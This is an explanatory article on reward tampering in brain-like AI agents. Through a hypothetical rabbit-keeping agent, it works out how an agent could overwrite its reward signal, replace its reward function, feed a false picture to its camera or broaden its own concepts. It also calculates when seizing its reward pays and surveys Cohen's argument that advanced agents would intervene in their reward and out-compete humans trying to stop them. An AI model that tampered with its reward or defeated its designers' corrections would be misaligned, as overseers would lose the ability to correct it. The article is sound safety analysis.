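# Motivation hacking and representation hacking in neuromorphic agents

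## How a learned motivation system works

A neuromorphic agent is an artificial agent that imitates the brain's essential computations, including those that determine what the agent wants. It has a few basic built-in rewards and learns the rest of its goals from experience, much as people do. If it understood its own workings well enough, it could raise its measure of success without achieving its goals, either by altering the mechanism that computes that measure or by altering its representation of the world. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a 2018 book chapter by Herd, Read and colleagues, calls the first motivation hacking and the second representation hacking. Both depend on the details of how the agent learns to value things.

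### What "neuromorphic" means

In computer engineering, "neuromorphic" usually describes hardware that copies the circuits of nerve cells. Jilk and colleagues (2017) instead use it for an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the full range of human thought) that imitates the essential computations of human cognition, on any convenient hardware. Hassabis and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, similarly look to the brain for algorithms, architectures and representations, and treat its physical machinery as less relevant. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, lists neuromorphic AGI alongside two other routes, AGI built from the ground up and whole brain emulation, which would reproduce a brain in software.

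Herd and colleagues look to brain research for a design because the brain is the only working general intelligence available to copy. Neuroscientists have detailed recordings from animal brains and rougher data from human scans, which the chapter describes as arguably close to a usable "design template". More speculatively, it adds that some theories in computational neuroscience hold that general thought uses the same learning mechanisms as sight and movement, arranged differently. Artificial networks were already near human level at some sensory tasks in 2018, so if those theories are right, general intelligence might be closer than it looks.

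AI research then mostly moved away from imitating the brain. By around 2020, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, many AI researchers had concluded that simple methods with massive computing power beat hand-crafted ones, and the language models that followed owe little to the brain. The brain is also an incomplete template. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, lists how brains balance competing sources of reward among the functions that matter for AI safety but that researchers have characterised poorly.

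People also disagree about whether copying the brain is a good idea. Jilk's *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* calls for an AGI that is neuromorphic throughout and that people raise much like a child, because humanity has millennia of experience raising children and none with alien minds. *Neuromorphic AI*, a LessWrong entry, argues against a loose copy of the brain because it would lack both an emulation's faithful replica of human values and the theoretical guarantees that a cleaner design might allow.

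### One decision, step by step

Suppose a neuromorphic agent looks after rabbits. (The numbers in this example are made up.) The agent has a world model, a learned model of how the world is and what the agent's actions would cause. The world model contains representations, which are concepts such as "rabbit", "hay" and "hutch". The agent also has a reward function, a fixed rule that its designers wrote. The reward function reads a scale under the feeding trough and outputs a number called the reward signal, which is 10 when the rabbits eat a meal and 0 otherwise.

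The world model generates a plan to carry hay from the barn to the trough. The value function, which is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward a state, plan or thought will lead to, scores this plan at 9. It scores another plan, sweeping the yard, at 2, so the agent carries the hay. The rabbits eat and the reward signal rises to 10. Credit assignment, the process that determines which representations gain or lose value when reward arrives, then adjusts the scores the agent will use in future.

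Herd and colleagues use "motivation system" to mean the mechanisms that estimate how far an action or a thought advances the agent's goals. They include thoughts because any agent has finite computing power and has to rank lines of reasoning as well as actions. For example, an agent may have to choose between wondering why the rabbits left half their hay yesterday and planning today's delivery, so it needs to estimate which is worth more.

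### The arithmetic of value

A reward now usually counts for more than the same reward later. The standard way to express this is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a meal worth 10 now is worth 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if it is two steps away. Starkweather and Uchida formally define a state's value as this sum in a review of dopamine research.

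The agent can't see its future rewards, so it has to estimate the sum. It does so by comparing its estimates at successive moments, a method known as temporal-difference learning. After each step it computes an error:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the value the agent had given to the state it is leaving, r is the reward it has just received, and V(next) is the value of the state it has reached. A positive error means things are going better than the agent estimated. The agent then shifts V(now) by a fraction of the error.

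The hay delivery can be treated as two steps, "carrying hay" and then "hay in the trough". The agent receives a reward of 10 as it completes the second step, which ends the delivery. The value of each step starts at 0, and the agent corrects each value by half the error.

| Delivery | Error at "carrying hay" | New value of "carrying hay" | Error at "hay in the trough" | New value of "hay in the trough" |
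|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

On the first delivery, only the last state gains value. On the second, the agent moves from "carrying hay" to "hay in the trough", which it now values at 5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and some of the value passes back to "carrying hay". After many deliveries, "hay in the trough" settles at 10 and "carrying hay" at 9, and the errors vanish because the agent's predictions are correct. If the rabbits then refuse a meal, the error at the trough is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

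Starkweather and Uchida cite experiments in rats, mice and other species that support the idea that dopamine neurons convey this error. These neurons respond to a cue that predicts reward, and their activity dips at the moment an expected reward fails to come. The older Rescorla–Wagner model of learning doesn't track time within a trial, so it doesn't necessarily predict either effect.

### Choosing with and without a forecast

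The rabbit keeper can use its values in two ways. In model-based choice, it uses its world model to predict what an action would bring about, then scores the predicted outcome. In model-free choice, it uses a value it has already stored, without predicting the outcome.

Suppose the hay has gone mouldy. A model-based chooser that notices the mould predicts that the rabbits won't eat the hay, scores that outcome near zero, and abandons the plan before lifting any hay. A model-free chooser still has a value of 9 stored for "carrying hay", so it sets off. The failed meal cuts the value of "hay in the trough" from 10 to 5, but "carrying hay" stays at 9 because "hay in the trough" was still valued at 10 when the agent reached it. The agent therefore sets off just as readily the next day, and only that second trip lowers the value of "carrying hay", to 6.75.

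Model-free choice is attractive because it takes little computation. An agent with ten options at each of five steps would have to forecast 100,000 sequences to consider them all. Herd and colleagues, drawing on a 2014 review by Dayan and Berridge, report that people seem to use model-based reasoning for only some of their decisions. Stored values may also reduce the computation needed for those decisions by letting the agent skip forecasts for branches that feel unpromising. Herd and colleagues expect machines to face the same pressure to limit forecasting, even machines with far more computing power than a brain. An agent that had to predict a whole future world before choosing each *thought* would think very slowly, and would probably lose out to a rival that used stored values to guide its thinking.

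### How means become wants

In the hay example, "carrying hay" never earned any reward itself. Its value of 9 came entirely from what followed it. Herd and colleagues use money as an example of the same process in people. People can learn to pursue money without an innate taste for it, because it reliably comes before things they do like. Herd and colleagues borrow the neuroscientist Read Montague's description of this ability as a human "superpower". It lets a new food, or an abstract idea such as truth, become motivating within one lifetime.

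In the arithmetic above, a temporal-difference value is only a prediction. If the rabbits gave up hay for good, the value of carrying it would sink towards zero after enough failed trips. The chapter makes the stronger claim that a representation that predicts reward becomes rewarding itself, so that people pursue it directly. Its examples are people who chase wealth or collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry. These are everyday observations rather than experiments, and some of them could be explained by money continuing to predict other rewards. The stronger claim still matters, because an agent whose means have turned into ends has goals that nobody specified.

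### Where the reward comes from

The rabbit keeper's designers wrote its reward function, but a brain's must come from evolution. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed how this works. A post in his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes thinks it "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are random early in life and become useful only through experience. The Steering Subsystem, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds the reactions that the genome specifies, including the rules for issuing reward. In Byrnes's admittedly oversimplified illustration, humans and squirrels have vaguely similar learning algorithms,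 but a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn.

The genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent "debt" or "soy sauce", so it can wire reward only to cues that the steering part detects with its own simpler senses. For example, a mouse flees from an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird. Byrnes argues that this reflex can't run through the visual cortex, because the cortex might store that pattern anywhere, or not at all.

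According to Asterisk, Byrnes explains how a person can feel shame in front of an admired colleague by proposing a set of circuits in the learning part, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering part. One predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, much like the value function, and others might predict goosebumps or tears. Each circuit keeps the inputs that help it predict and loses the rest, which connects learned concepts to old reactions. Similarly, the rabbit keeper's designers can attach reward to the trough scale but not to "healthy rabbit", because that concept forms during learning and they don't choose where. "Rabbit" gains value only because rabbits repeatedly appear shortly before the scale moves.

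Byrnes concludes that engineers could copy the learning part and leave out the human drives, which is hard to reconcile with Jilk's hopes for a machine with a human upbringing. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes the result as a reward function slot, which engineers could fill with anything, such as a drive to raise a company's bank balance. Leaving the slot empty would be no better. Byrnes says that if MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by planning, always received a reward of 0, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice.

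The two-part picture is a contested hypothesis. In Byrnes's summary of opinion, which he calls caricatured, the supporters include connectionist neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly, who co-wrote the 2018 chapter. The opponents include Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Joshua Tenenbaum, whose work treats much of the mind's structure as innate. An earlier paper, *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), proposed a related idea, that the brain optimises many cost functions within a pre-structured architecture.

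Asterisk's essay is sympathetic to Byrnes but calls his theory "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put its specific instructions there. The finding is much weaker evidence on whether the cortex starts out blank, which Pinker's side disputes. The essay's evidence from songbirds bears more directly on reward. A young bird memorises a tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to that memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal. So a brain can compute reward from something it has learned, and can change how it does so depending on the situation.

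Hacking would be possible even if Byrnes were wrong about anatomy. However the cortex works, an engineer could build a fixed reward function and a learner that trains on it. If Pinker's side is right, the main mistake would be assuming that a copy of the brain would acquire nearly all its concepts and goals by learning.

### Where an agent could interfere

The most direct target is the reward signal. The rabbit keeper could overwrite the number after it leaves the reward function, so that 10 arrives at every step whether or not a rabbit has eaten. Ordinary learning would then raise the value of standing idle to 100, where it equals 10 plus 0.9 times itself.

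The agent could instead leave the reward signal alone and set its learned value for "standing idle" to 100. This edit would fade unless the agent also switched off its own learning. The first idle step would bring no reward and an error of 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10, which would lower the value to 95, and later steps would lower it further. Herd and colleagues call both kinds of tampering motivation hacking.

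Representation hacking changes the concepts that the value function scores. The keeper could broaden its concept of "rabbit" until a film of rabbits eating activated it as strongly as real rabbits eating. The keeper would then give the film the same score as the real animals when choosing what to do, even though no number in its motivation system had changed.

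## Motivation hacking, representation hacking and specification error

A rabbit keeper that overwrites its own reward signal changes its motivation on purpose. An agent's goals can also shift unintentionally because it keeps learning. Herd and colleagues sort these changes into four kinds, based on whether the agent intended the change and whether it affects the agent's motivations or its representations. All four can happen to an agent whose designers gave it good goals, so they differ from the problem of giving an agent bad goals at the start.

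### Drift and hacking

Motivation drift is an unplanned change in what the agent values that happens through learning. The chapter's example is a person who learns to like mushrooms, and their idea of a mushroom needn't change for this to happen. People also switch political preferences, and some go from hating drugs to using them and back again.

Representation drift is an unplanned change in what an agent's concepts cover, caused by learning. For example, someone who protects pets may decide that "pets" should include cows and start protecting cows too, though their attitude to pets hasn't changed. Precise definitions don't remove the problem. Herd and colleagues cite a 2016 thesis by Pärnpuu about an agent whose goal is to make as many diamonds as possible. A diamond is a simple arrangement of carbon atoms, but the agent might misapply even that definition once it learned about quarks.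 Byrnes describes a closely related problem, which he calls concept extrapolation, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. A concept such as "human flourishing" is a fuzzy bundle of associations that changes as the agent learns, so a motivation system built on it rests on "shifting sand".

In motivation hacking, the agent makes the change on purpose, so that its goals become easier to satisfy. Herd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an implant that produces constant ecstasy, pauses long enough for its owner to meet their physical needs, and has none of the usual drawbacks of drugs. Real drugs are poor at providing rewarding experiences over the long term, but a machine that could edit its own reward system would have something like the perfect drug. The only real downside would be that it stopped pursuing its other goals.

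Representation hacking is deliberate too, and it includes tampering with whatever feeds into the agent's representations. In the chapter's example, an agent that values cute, fluffy bunnies decides to simulate them because that is easier than creating places where physical bunnies could live.

The older term "wireheading" covers both kinds of hacking, and the distinction between them isn't sharp. Herd and colleagues class Buddhism as representation hacking because it advocates reinterpreting events, but add that it probably involves motivation hacking too. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short online glossary, lists meditation as a change to the reward function. A person who no longer minds insults may have changed what an insult means to them or how much insults matter to them, and an observer would struggle to tell which.

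Some cases are neither drift nor hacking. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a hypothetical AGI that accidentally alters its reward function while improving itself. The agent didn't intend the change, and ordinary learning didn't produce it.

### Five ways to fail the rabbits

A specification error is a reward function or stated goal that rewards the wrong thing even when the agent's machinery computes it correctly. The rabbit keeper's designers want well-fed rabbits, but the scale under the trough shows only that a meal is gone, not which animal ate it. The keeper discovers that the neighbour's goats empty a trough faster than the rabbits, so it lets the goats in. The rabbits go hungry even though the scale is accurate and the arithmetic is correct.

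The designers respond by hanging a camera over the trough and paying 10 only when the picture shows rabbits eating a meal. Suppose that the new rule recognises rabbits without error. The keeper could still fail in four ways:

- Months of deliveries have made hay attractive in itself, and the keeper spends its mornings restacking the barn.
- The keeper learns some zoology, concludes that hares are a sort of rabbit, and carries half the hay out to the hares in the next field.
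- The keeper replaces the reward function with one that pays 10 at every step, then stands idle.
- The keeper fixes a screen in front of the camera and plays a film of rabbits eating.

In the table, a "perfectly written" reward is a rule that pays for exactly what the designers want whenever it receives true information.

| Failure | What went wrong | Would a perfectly written reward have prevented it? |
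|---|---|---|
| Specification error: goats eat the hay | The rule paid for an empty trough | Yes |
| Motivation drift: the keeper restacks the barn | A means acquired value of its own | Not reliably, though later rewards might correct it |
| Representation drift: the keeper feeds hares | "Rabbit" came to cover more animals | Not reliably, though later rewards might correct it |
| Motivation hacking: the keeper replaces the rule | The designers' rule no longer sets the reward | No |
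| Representation hacking: the keeper plays a film to the camera | The rule judged a false picture | Not unless the rule can also detect false pictures |

Drift leaves the reward rule in place, so the rule can still correct the keeper. Under the camera rule, the keeper earns nothing for hay that hares eat, so its value for feeding hares should fall, just as its value for carrying mouldy hay did. Replacing the rule removes that correction, because the reward then arrives whatever the keeper does.

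### Why rewriting the goal doesn't stop motivation hacking

One way to distinguish the case of the goats from that of the replaced rule is to score each outcome with the designers' original rule. The trough rule gives the goats' meal a 10, so the rule is at fault. The camera rule gives an idle keeper 0, but the keeper still collects 10 because the camera rule no longer determines its reward. A specification error is a mistake in the design, and the agent's machinery computes the score as designed. Motivation hacking occurs when the agent subverts that computation, whether or not the design is right.

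The repairs therefore differ. A better rule fixed the goat problem, but the keeper can replace a better rule as easily as a worse one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the original reward function can't punish the agent once a new function is in place. The designers could add a penalty of, say, 50 points for touching the computer that holds the rule. A keeper that chose whatever brought the most future reward would still accept a single loss of 50 points to install a rule that gives it 1,000 at every later step. Whether a brain-like agent would choose this way is disputed, but the wording of the rule doesn't settle it.

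Preventing tampering doesn't fix a bad rule either. Everitt and colleagues propose designs that would remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward, but they say that these designs leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function. A keeper with such a design and the original trough rule would leave the rule alone and keep feeding goats.

Tampering can also stop designers from correcting their mistakes. Everitt and colleagues simulate a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds but mistakenly reward rocks at first. If the agent visits the user's square, the rewards change to the intended ones, +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. Two other squares let the agent change the rewards itself. An agent that maximises the reward it receives uses them to set both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds, so the designers'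 correction fails.

### The film in front of the camera

The film is harder to classify. The camera rule runs as its designers wrote it and gives a reward of 10 for a picture of rabbits eating. If the same rule were applied to the trough itself, it would give 0. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the reward function's input, as opposed to tampering with the function itself. They are not entirely consistent about how to classify it. They say in the introduction that reward tampering excludes "gaming" a reward function, but in a later section they call input tampering a specific variety of gaming.

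The ambiguity is reasonable because a better rule can help here. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, a reward function exists that avoids input tampering. It would be based on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and would give reward only if the agent had acted in that way. In one version of their grid, the agent would receive reward only for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. An equivalent rule for the keeper would reward only the exact movements that carry hay to the trough, so setting up a screen would bring no reward. They concede that such a rule wouldn't be useful in practice, because designers who could write it could usually program the behaviour directly.

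Herd and colleagues also treat representation hacking as partly a problem of specification. Besides their measures against motivation hacking, they would require designers to define goals so carefully that simulations can't fulfil them. They suggest this may add relatively little work, since any worthwhile goal is already hard to define. So the claim that rewriting the goal can't prevent hacking is strong for motivation hacking but weaker for representation hacking.

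Rewriting helps less when the keeper edits its own concepts. Suppose it leaves the camera alone but broadens "rabbit" until a film on a screen in the barn counts. The camera rule gives no reward for the film, so a keeper that keeps learning from reward may eventually lose interest in it. A keeper that plans by checking predicted outcomes against a fixed goal, such as "feed real rabbits", doesn't get this correction. Its designers could reword the goal, but the keeper would interpret the new wording with concepts it can also edit.

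Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem for a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as input. One predictive model might encode 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches models, the reward function rewards the opposite behaviour, even though the world has not changed. They note that such a switch could come from tampering or from further training, which matches the chapter's distinction between representation hacking and representation drift.

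### Where other authors draw the line

Byrnes treats wireheading as a special case of specification gaming, which he also calls reward hacking. In *steve2152's Shortform*, he defines it as getting a high reward through strategies that whoever set up the reward didn't want. The replaced rule fits this definition because whoever installed the camera didn't want the keeper to bypass it. Much of the disagreement with Herd and colleagues is therefore about terminology.

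Byrnes has a substantive reason for grouping the cases, though. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that learning keeps adjusting an agent's desires until they fit the reward function too well, including its errors and edge cases. The goats and the replaced rule are both ways to get more reward, so the same pressure leads towards both. If he is right, limiting when the agent's desires can update might reduce both problems. The distinction above still holds, because two faults with the same cause can need different repairs once they have occurred.

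*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) formally defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward in a way that causes poor performance on the true reward. This definition fits the goats better than the idle keeper. Goats at the trough raise the proxy score and leave the rabbits hungry. The idle keeper doesn't do well even on the proxy, unless the proxy means the number that reaches the keeper after the tampering.

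*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) calls wireheading a subset of reward hacking, but the two don't overlap if its definitions are taken literally. It describes reward hacking as exploiting a function that correctly measures what its designers meant it to measure, and wireheading as interfering with the measurement. It also lists as reward hacking a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object, which looks more like interference with the measurement. The paper agrees with the practical distinction drawn here, saying that reward hacking calls for better specification, while wireheading calls for designs in which agents don't control their reward signals.

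Their mathematical model gives a more precise test. A task-focused action affects what the reward function observes only by changing the state of the world, while a wireheading action changes the observation in some other way. Letting in the goats is task-focused, because the trough does get lighter. Putting a screen in front of the lens looks like wireheading, but the screen is also part of the world, and the camera shows it accurately. Everitt and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering only the features that matter to the task. The screen then counts as wireheading, because the relevant feature is whether rabbits are eating, and the picture no longer depends on it.

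*Clarifying wireheading terminology* draws a simpler contrast between caring about the real world "in the wrong way" and not caring about it. The goat plan requires real hay and goats, whereas overwriting a reward signal requires nothing outside the computer. In the glossary, "wireheading" means only tampering with the signal. Everitt and Hutter also separated the reward signal from the reward function in 2018, because a corrupted signal affects the reward only at the current step, while a corrupted function may have lasting effects.

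| What the keeper does | Herd and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets goats empty the trough | Outside the four kinds | Gaming | Specification gaming |
| Overwrites the reward signal | Motivation hacking | Reward function tampering | Wireheading |
| Replaces the reward function | Motivation hacking | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering |
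| Plays a film to the camera | Representation hacking | Input tampering | Input tampering |
| Broadens its concept of "rabbit" on purpose | Representation hacking | Tampering with the predictive model | No entry |

Most of the differences in the table are only in terminology. Broadening the concept of "rabbit" is an exception. It also falls outside Byrnes's definition, because a keeper that has only changed its concept receives no extra reward.

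### Does hacking have to be deliberate?

Herd and colleagues require hacking to be deliberate, whereas Everitt and colleagues define tampering by cause and effect. Under the second definition, an agent has an incentive to tamper if it can change its reward process in a way that would increase the reward it observes, even if it doesn't understand what it is doing. Everitt and colleagues mention Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more "likes". If the hypothesis is true and the algorithms are meant to serve useful content, Everitt and colleagues would say that existing systems already tamper. Herd and colleagues would call it hacking only if the algorithms did it deliberately.

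Africa and Ting trained language models that grade their own answers, and the models' grades rose when those grades determined the reward. This is tampering in the causal sense, but the rise alone is not enough evidence that a model planned to subvert its own scoring.

### Is wireheading a real category?

Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, argues that wireheading exists only relative to some desired goal. He imagines an AI that earns its reward when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the AI's owners want the inspector to press the button and go away, then the AI is doing what its owners want, even though its software and behaviour are the same as before.

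Armstrong is right that behaviour alone can't identify wireheading, and Everitt and colleagues' definitions reflect this. Designers assume that certain conditions will hold, such as that the agent won't edit its reward function's source code, and function tampering means causing one of those conditions to fail. In the grid, the squares that switch the payments are ordinary squares until someone specifies that they stand for the reward function. Specification error also depends on the designers' intentions. The trough rule would be fine if they had wanted to fatten goats. Armstrong's example therefore gives no reason to merge wireheading with specification error, because designers who know what they intended can still ask whether the rule was wrong or the agent interfered with it.

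### Two other things that are not hacking

People also say "reward hacking" when a language model cheats on a task given in words. *confusion around the term reward hacking* calls this task gaming and distinguishes it from exploiting a badly specified reward during training. The two often coincide, but a model can learn to cheat even when its training labels are perfect, for example from documents about reward hacking. Byrnes similarly objects to using the term for lying and cheating by OpenAI's o3 model. If the designers told the keeper to have the rabbits fed by noon and it falsified the feeding log, that would be task gaming. It would be motivation or representation hacking only if the keeper had also changed how it scored or understood the result.

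Goal misgeneralisation happens when the goals an agent learned worked in training but produce the wrong behaviour in a new situation. Suppose the rabbits have always lived beside the barn, and the keeper has learned to value filling the trough there. The designers move the rabbits and the camera to a far field, but the keeper keeps filling the old trough. Its values and concepts haven't changed, so neither kind of drift has occurred, and it hasn't tampered with anything. The camera rule is also correct, since it gives no reward for the uneaten hay.

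In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes goal misgeneralisation as what goes wrong when an agent's desires fail to update, and specification gaming as what goes wrong when updates to its desires make things worse. If the keeper continues to learn, the unrewarded deliveries will lower the value it assigns to the old trough, and it will gradually stop making the mistake.

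The mistake could persist if the keeper avoided the experiences that would correct it. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid cigarettes so they don't get addicted, and suggests that an AGI might avoid some situations for the same reason or adjust its own learning rate. The keeper would then be deliberately interfering with its own motivation system to keep its existing goals, whereas a motivation hacker changes the system to make its goals easier to satisfy.

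## The view that a capable reward learner will seize its own reward

A reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from reward, may choose between plans by predicting the total future reward each would bring. One of those plans is to take control of the reward signal. Herd and colleagues conclude that the agent will carry out this hack once it finds it plausible and likely enough to succeed. This can happen without any malfunction, because the agent only has to predict reward well and act on its predictions.

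### What the rabbit keeper stands to gain

Suppose that a day of honest care earns the keeper a reward of 1. The keeper could instead spend 10 days breaking into the computer that issues its reward, earn nothing in that time, and then set the signal to 100 a day for good. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, the two plans are worth:

care = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100

hack = 0.99¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (1 − 0.99) ≈ 9,044

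The attempt might fail. If failure is worth 0, perhaps because the designers scrap the keeper, an attempt with probability p of success is worth 9,044p. That is more than 100 whenever p is above about 1.1 per cent, so the keeper would try the hack even if it expected only a 2 per cent chance of success.

The threshold depends much more on some of these numbers than on others:

| Change to the example | The hack wins if its chance of success is above |
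|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| After a failure, the keeper can go back to honest care | 0.1% |
| The daily discount factor is 0.9 | 2.9% |
| The hack pays 2 a day | 55% |
| The hack pays 1 a day | Never wins |
| The daily discount factor is 0.6 | Never wins |
| Only the next 10 days count | Never wins |

Making the keeper less patient does little to deter the hack until the keeper becomes very impatient. If the hack were certain to succeed, the keeper would prefer it at any daily discount factor above about 0.63. The size of the reward matters more. If the signal can't go above 1 and honest care already earns 1 every day, the keeper has nothing to gain from hacking. Designers could cap the signal for this reason, but a cap removes the incentive only if honest work reliably earns close to the maximum. A keeper whose rabbits skip half their meals earns about 0.5 a day, so it would gain from a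 hack that gave it 1.

The calculation also assumes three things about the keeper. It has to rank plans by the reward it will actually receive, rather than by whether the rabbits will be fed. Its world model has to include the reward computer as something its actions can change. And it has to think of the hack, which it may not do if it considers only a few plans at a time.

Everitt and colleagues argue that people can easily see how tampering would raise an agent's reward, so there is no principled reason why an advanced learning system couldn't see it too. They leave open whether this would require sophisticated causal reasoning or could happen in other ways. Their argument makes it hard to count on a system never noticing the hack, but it doesn't show that a system that notices the hack will choose it.

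### Agents that can edit themselves

Early versions of this argument concerned AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner that no real computer could run. According to a LessWrong entry edited by Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, leaving its users unable to train it to do what they wanted.

AIXI is an awkward model for self-modification because the theory places the agent's mind outside its environment. Laurent Orseau, who researches idealised agents, explained in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser that a real AI program, by contrast, is part of the world, which computes it. He added that tampering with source code is even easier than tampering with a human brain.

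In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) moved towards a more realistic model, with agents that resemble AIXI but can modify their own code, which the environment can read. They compared agents that seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions or knowledge. They used a test they call the Simpleton Gambit, named after a trivial agent that always does the same thing, to examine whether each kind of agent would choose to modify itself to its own detriment.

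The work also made these agents mortal in a sense. In the companion paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau explain that an agent able to rewrite itself can end up with code that no longer optimises what the original agent was built to optimise. They also let agents control their own inputs through a device called a delusion box, and conclude that the reward-seeking agent would use it to give itself the maximum reward.

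These arguments are about ideal agents that can find the best of all possible plans, so they show what perfect reward maximisation would lead to. They are much weaker evidence about a brain-like agent that has limited computing power and acts on stored values much of the time. Ring and Orseau also present most of their conclusions as "statements" with supporting "arguments" rather than as theorems.

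Many writers still accept the conclusion for reinforcement learners. Herd and colleagues describe it as the general belief and cite both 2011 papers among its sources. They also report that Roman Yampolskiy's 2014 review, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, found that nobody had yet proposed a convincing countermeasure. The review predates the designs that Everitt and colleagues proposed.

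### The pleasure device

Herd and colleagues use the imaginary ecstasy implant to explain the argument from a person's point of view. A person who judged the offer by their current goals, such as raising their children or finishing a book, would refuse, because they would stop caring about those goals and wouldn't achieve them. They could instead judge it by the total reward they would receive over the rest of their life. A rational agent that cared only about that total would accept, because the implant offers far more reward than ordinary life does.

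Many readers will feel that they would refuse, which is some evidence that people don't simply maximise future reward. But it isn't evidence that an agent that did maximise it would refuse, and it doesn't settle whether a copy of the brain would be such an agent.

The keeper has never experienced the hack, but its value function might still score the hack highly. Herd and colleagues suggest that a value function could generalise from earlier rewards. People have never tried the implant, but they have discovered new pleasures before, and "a new, easy source of pleasure" has become attractive because earlier examples led to reward. Similarly, a keeper whose reward rose every time it found a better kind of feed might learn to value new sources of reward in general. It could then be drawn to the hack without calculating that it is worth 9,044.

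This makes the argument more relevant to a neuromorphic agent, but also less certain. Generalising from better feed might give the hack only a modest score, which the keeper's attachment to its rabbits could outweigh. The chapter reports no experiment that measures the strength of the effect.

### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They treat reward as information about the world. The designers send a large reward when something satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that is. One possibility is that the designers wanted the reward itself to be sent, and no observation can refute this.

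The rabbit keeper could hypothesize that reward comes from rabbits eating, or that it comes from a high number in a particular memory cell of the reward computer. On ordinary days both hypotheses make the same predictions, because the number is high exactly when the rabbits have eaten. The keeper could test them by holding a picture of well-fed rabbits in front of the camera on a day when the rabbits haven't eaten. If the reward arrives, the rabbit hypothesis is wrong. If it doesn't, the memory-cell hypothesis still fits, because the cell held a low number. The memory-cell hypothesis always fits because every reward the keeper sees has passed through the cell.

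Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022) sets out the six assumptions behind the result. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how an unfamiliar environment works.
2. An advanced agent planning under uncertainty will probably understand the costs and benefits of learning more, and act rationally on that understanding.
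3. The agent probably won't start with a large bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal.
4. The agent can run an experiment to separate the two hypotheses, and the experiment is cheap whichever hypothesis is true.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible.

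The first four explain why the agent would try to control its reward, and the last two explain why people would probably fail to stop it.

Critics of the first assumption say that an agent trained on reward needn't think about where reward comes from, because it needn't be trying to get reward at all. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that is given a series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to find out what produces reward in each game and then do that. He expects an agent that has learned this strategy to consider it elsewhere too. The example is good evidence that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately, but weaker evidence that the agent would go on to treat the machinery outside the game as another way to score.

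Cohen concedes more on the third assumption. A program that has only seen chessboards could reasonably favour the hypothesis that reward comes from winning, because a world that is just a chessboard is far simpler to describe than the Earth with a computer on it that simulates chess. He expects this advantage in simplicity to disappear for agents that do useful work in the real world, since they need a model of that world anyway.

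For a brain-like agent, the third assumption looks like the weakest of the six. The agent in Cohen's argument compares hypotheses about its goal and has no strong prior attachment to either. The rabbit keeper gains values in the order it has experiences, so "rabbit" may have been valuable to it for years before it learns that the reward computer has memory cells. That attachment could work like the bias that the assumption rules out.

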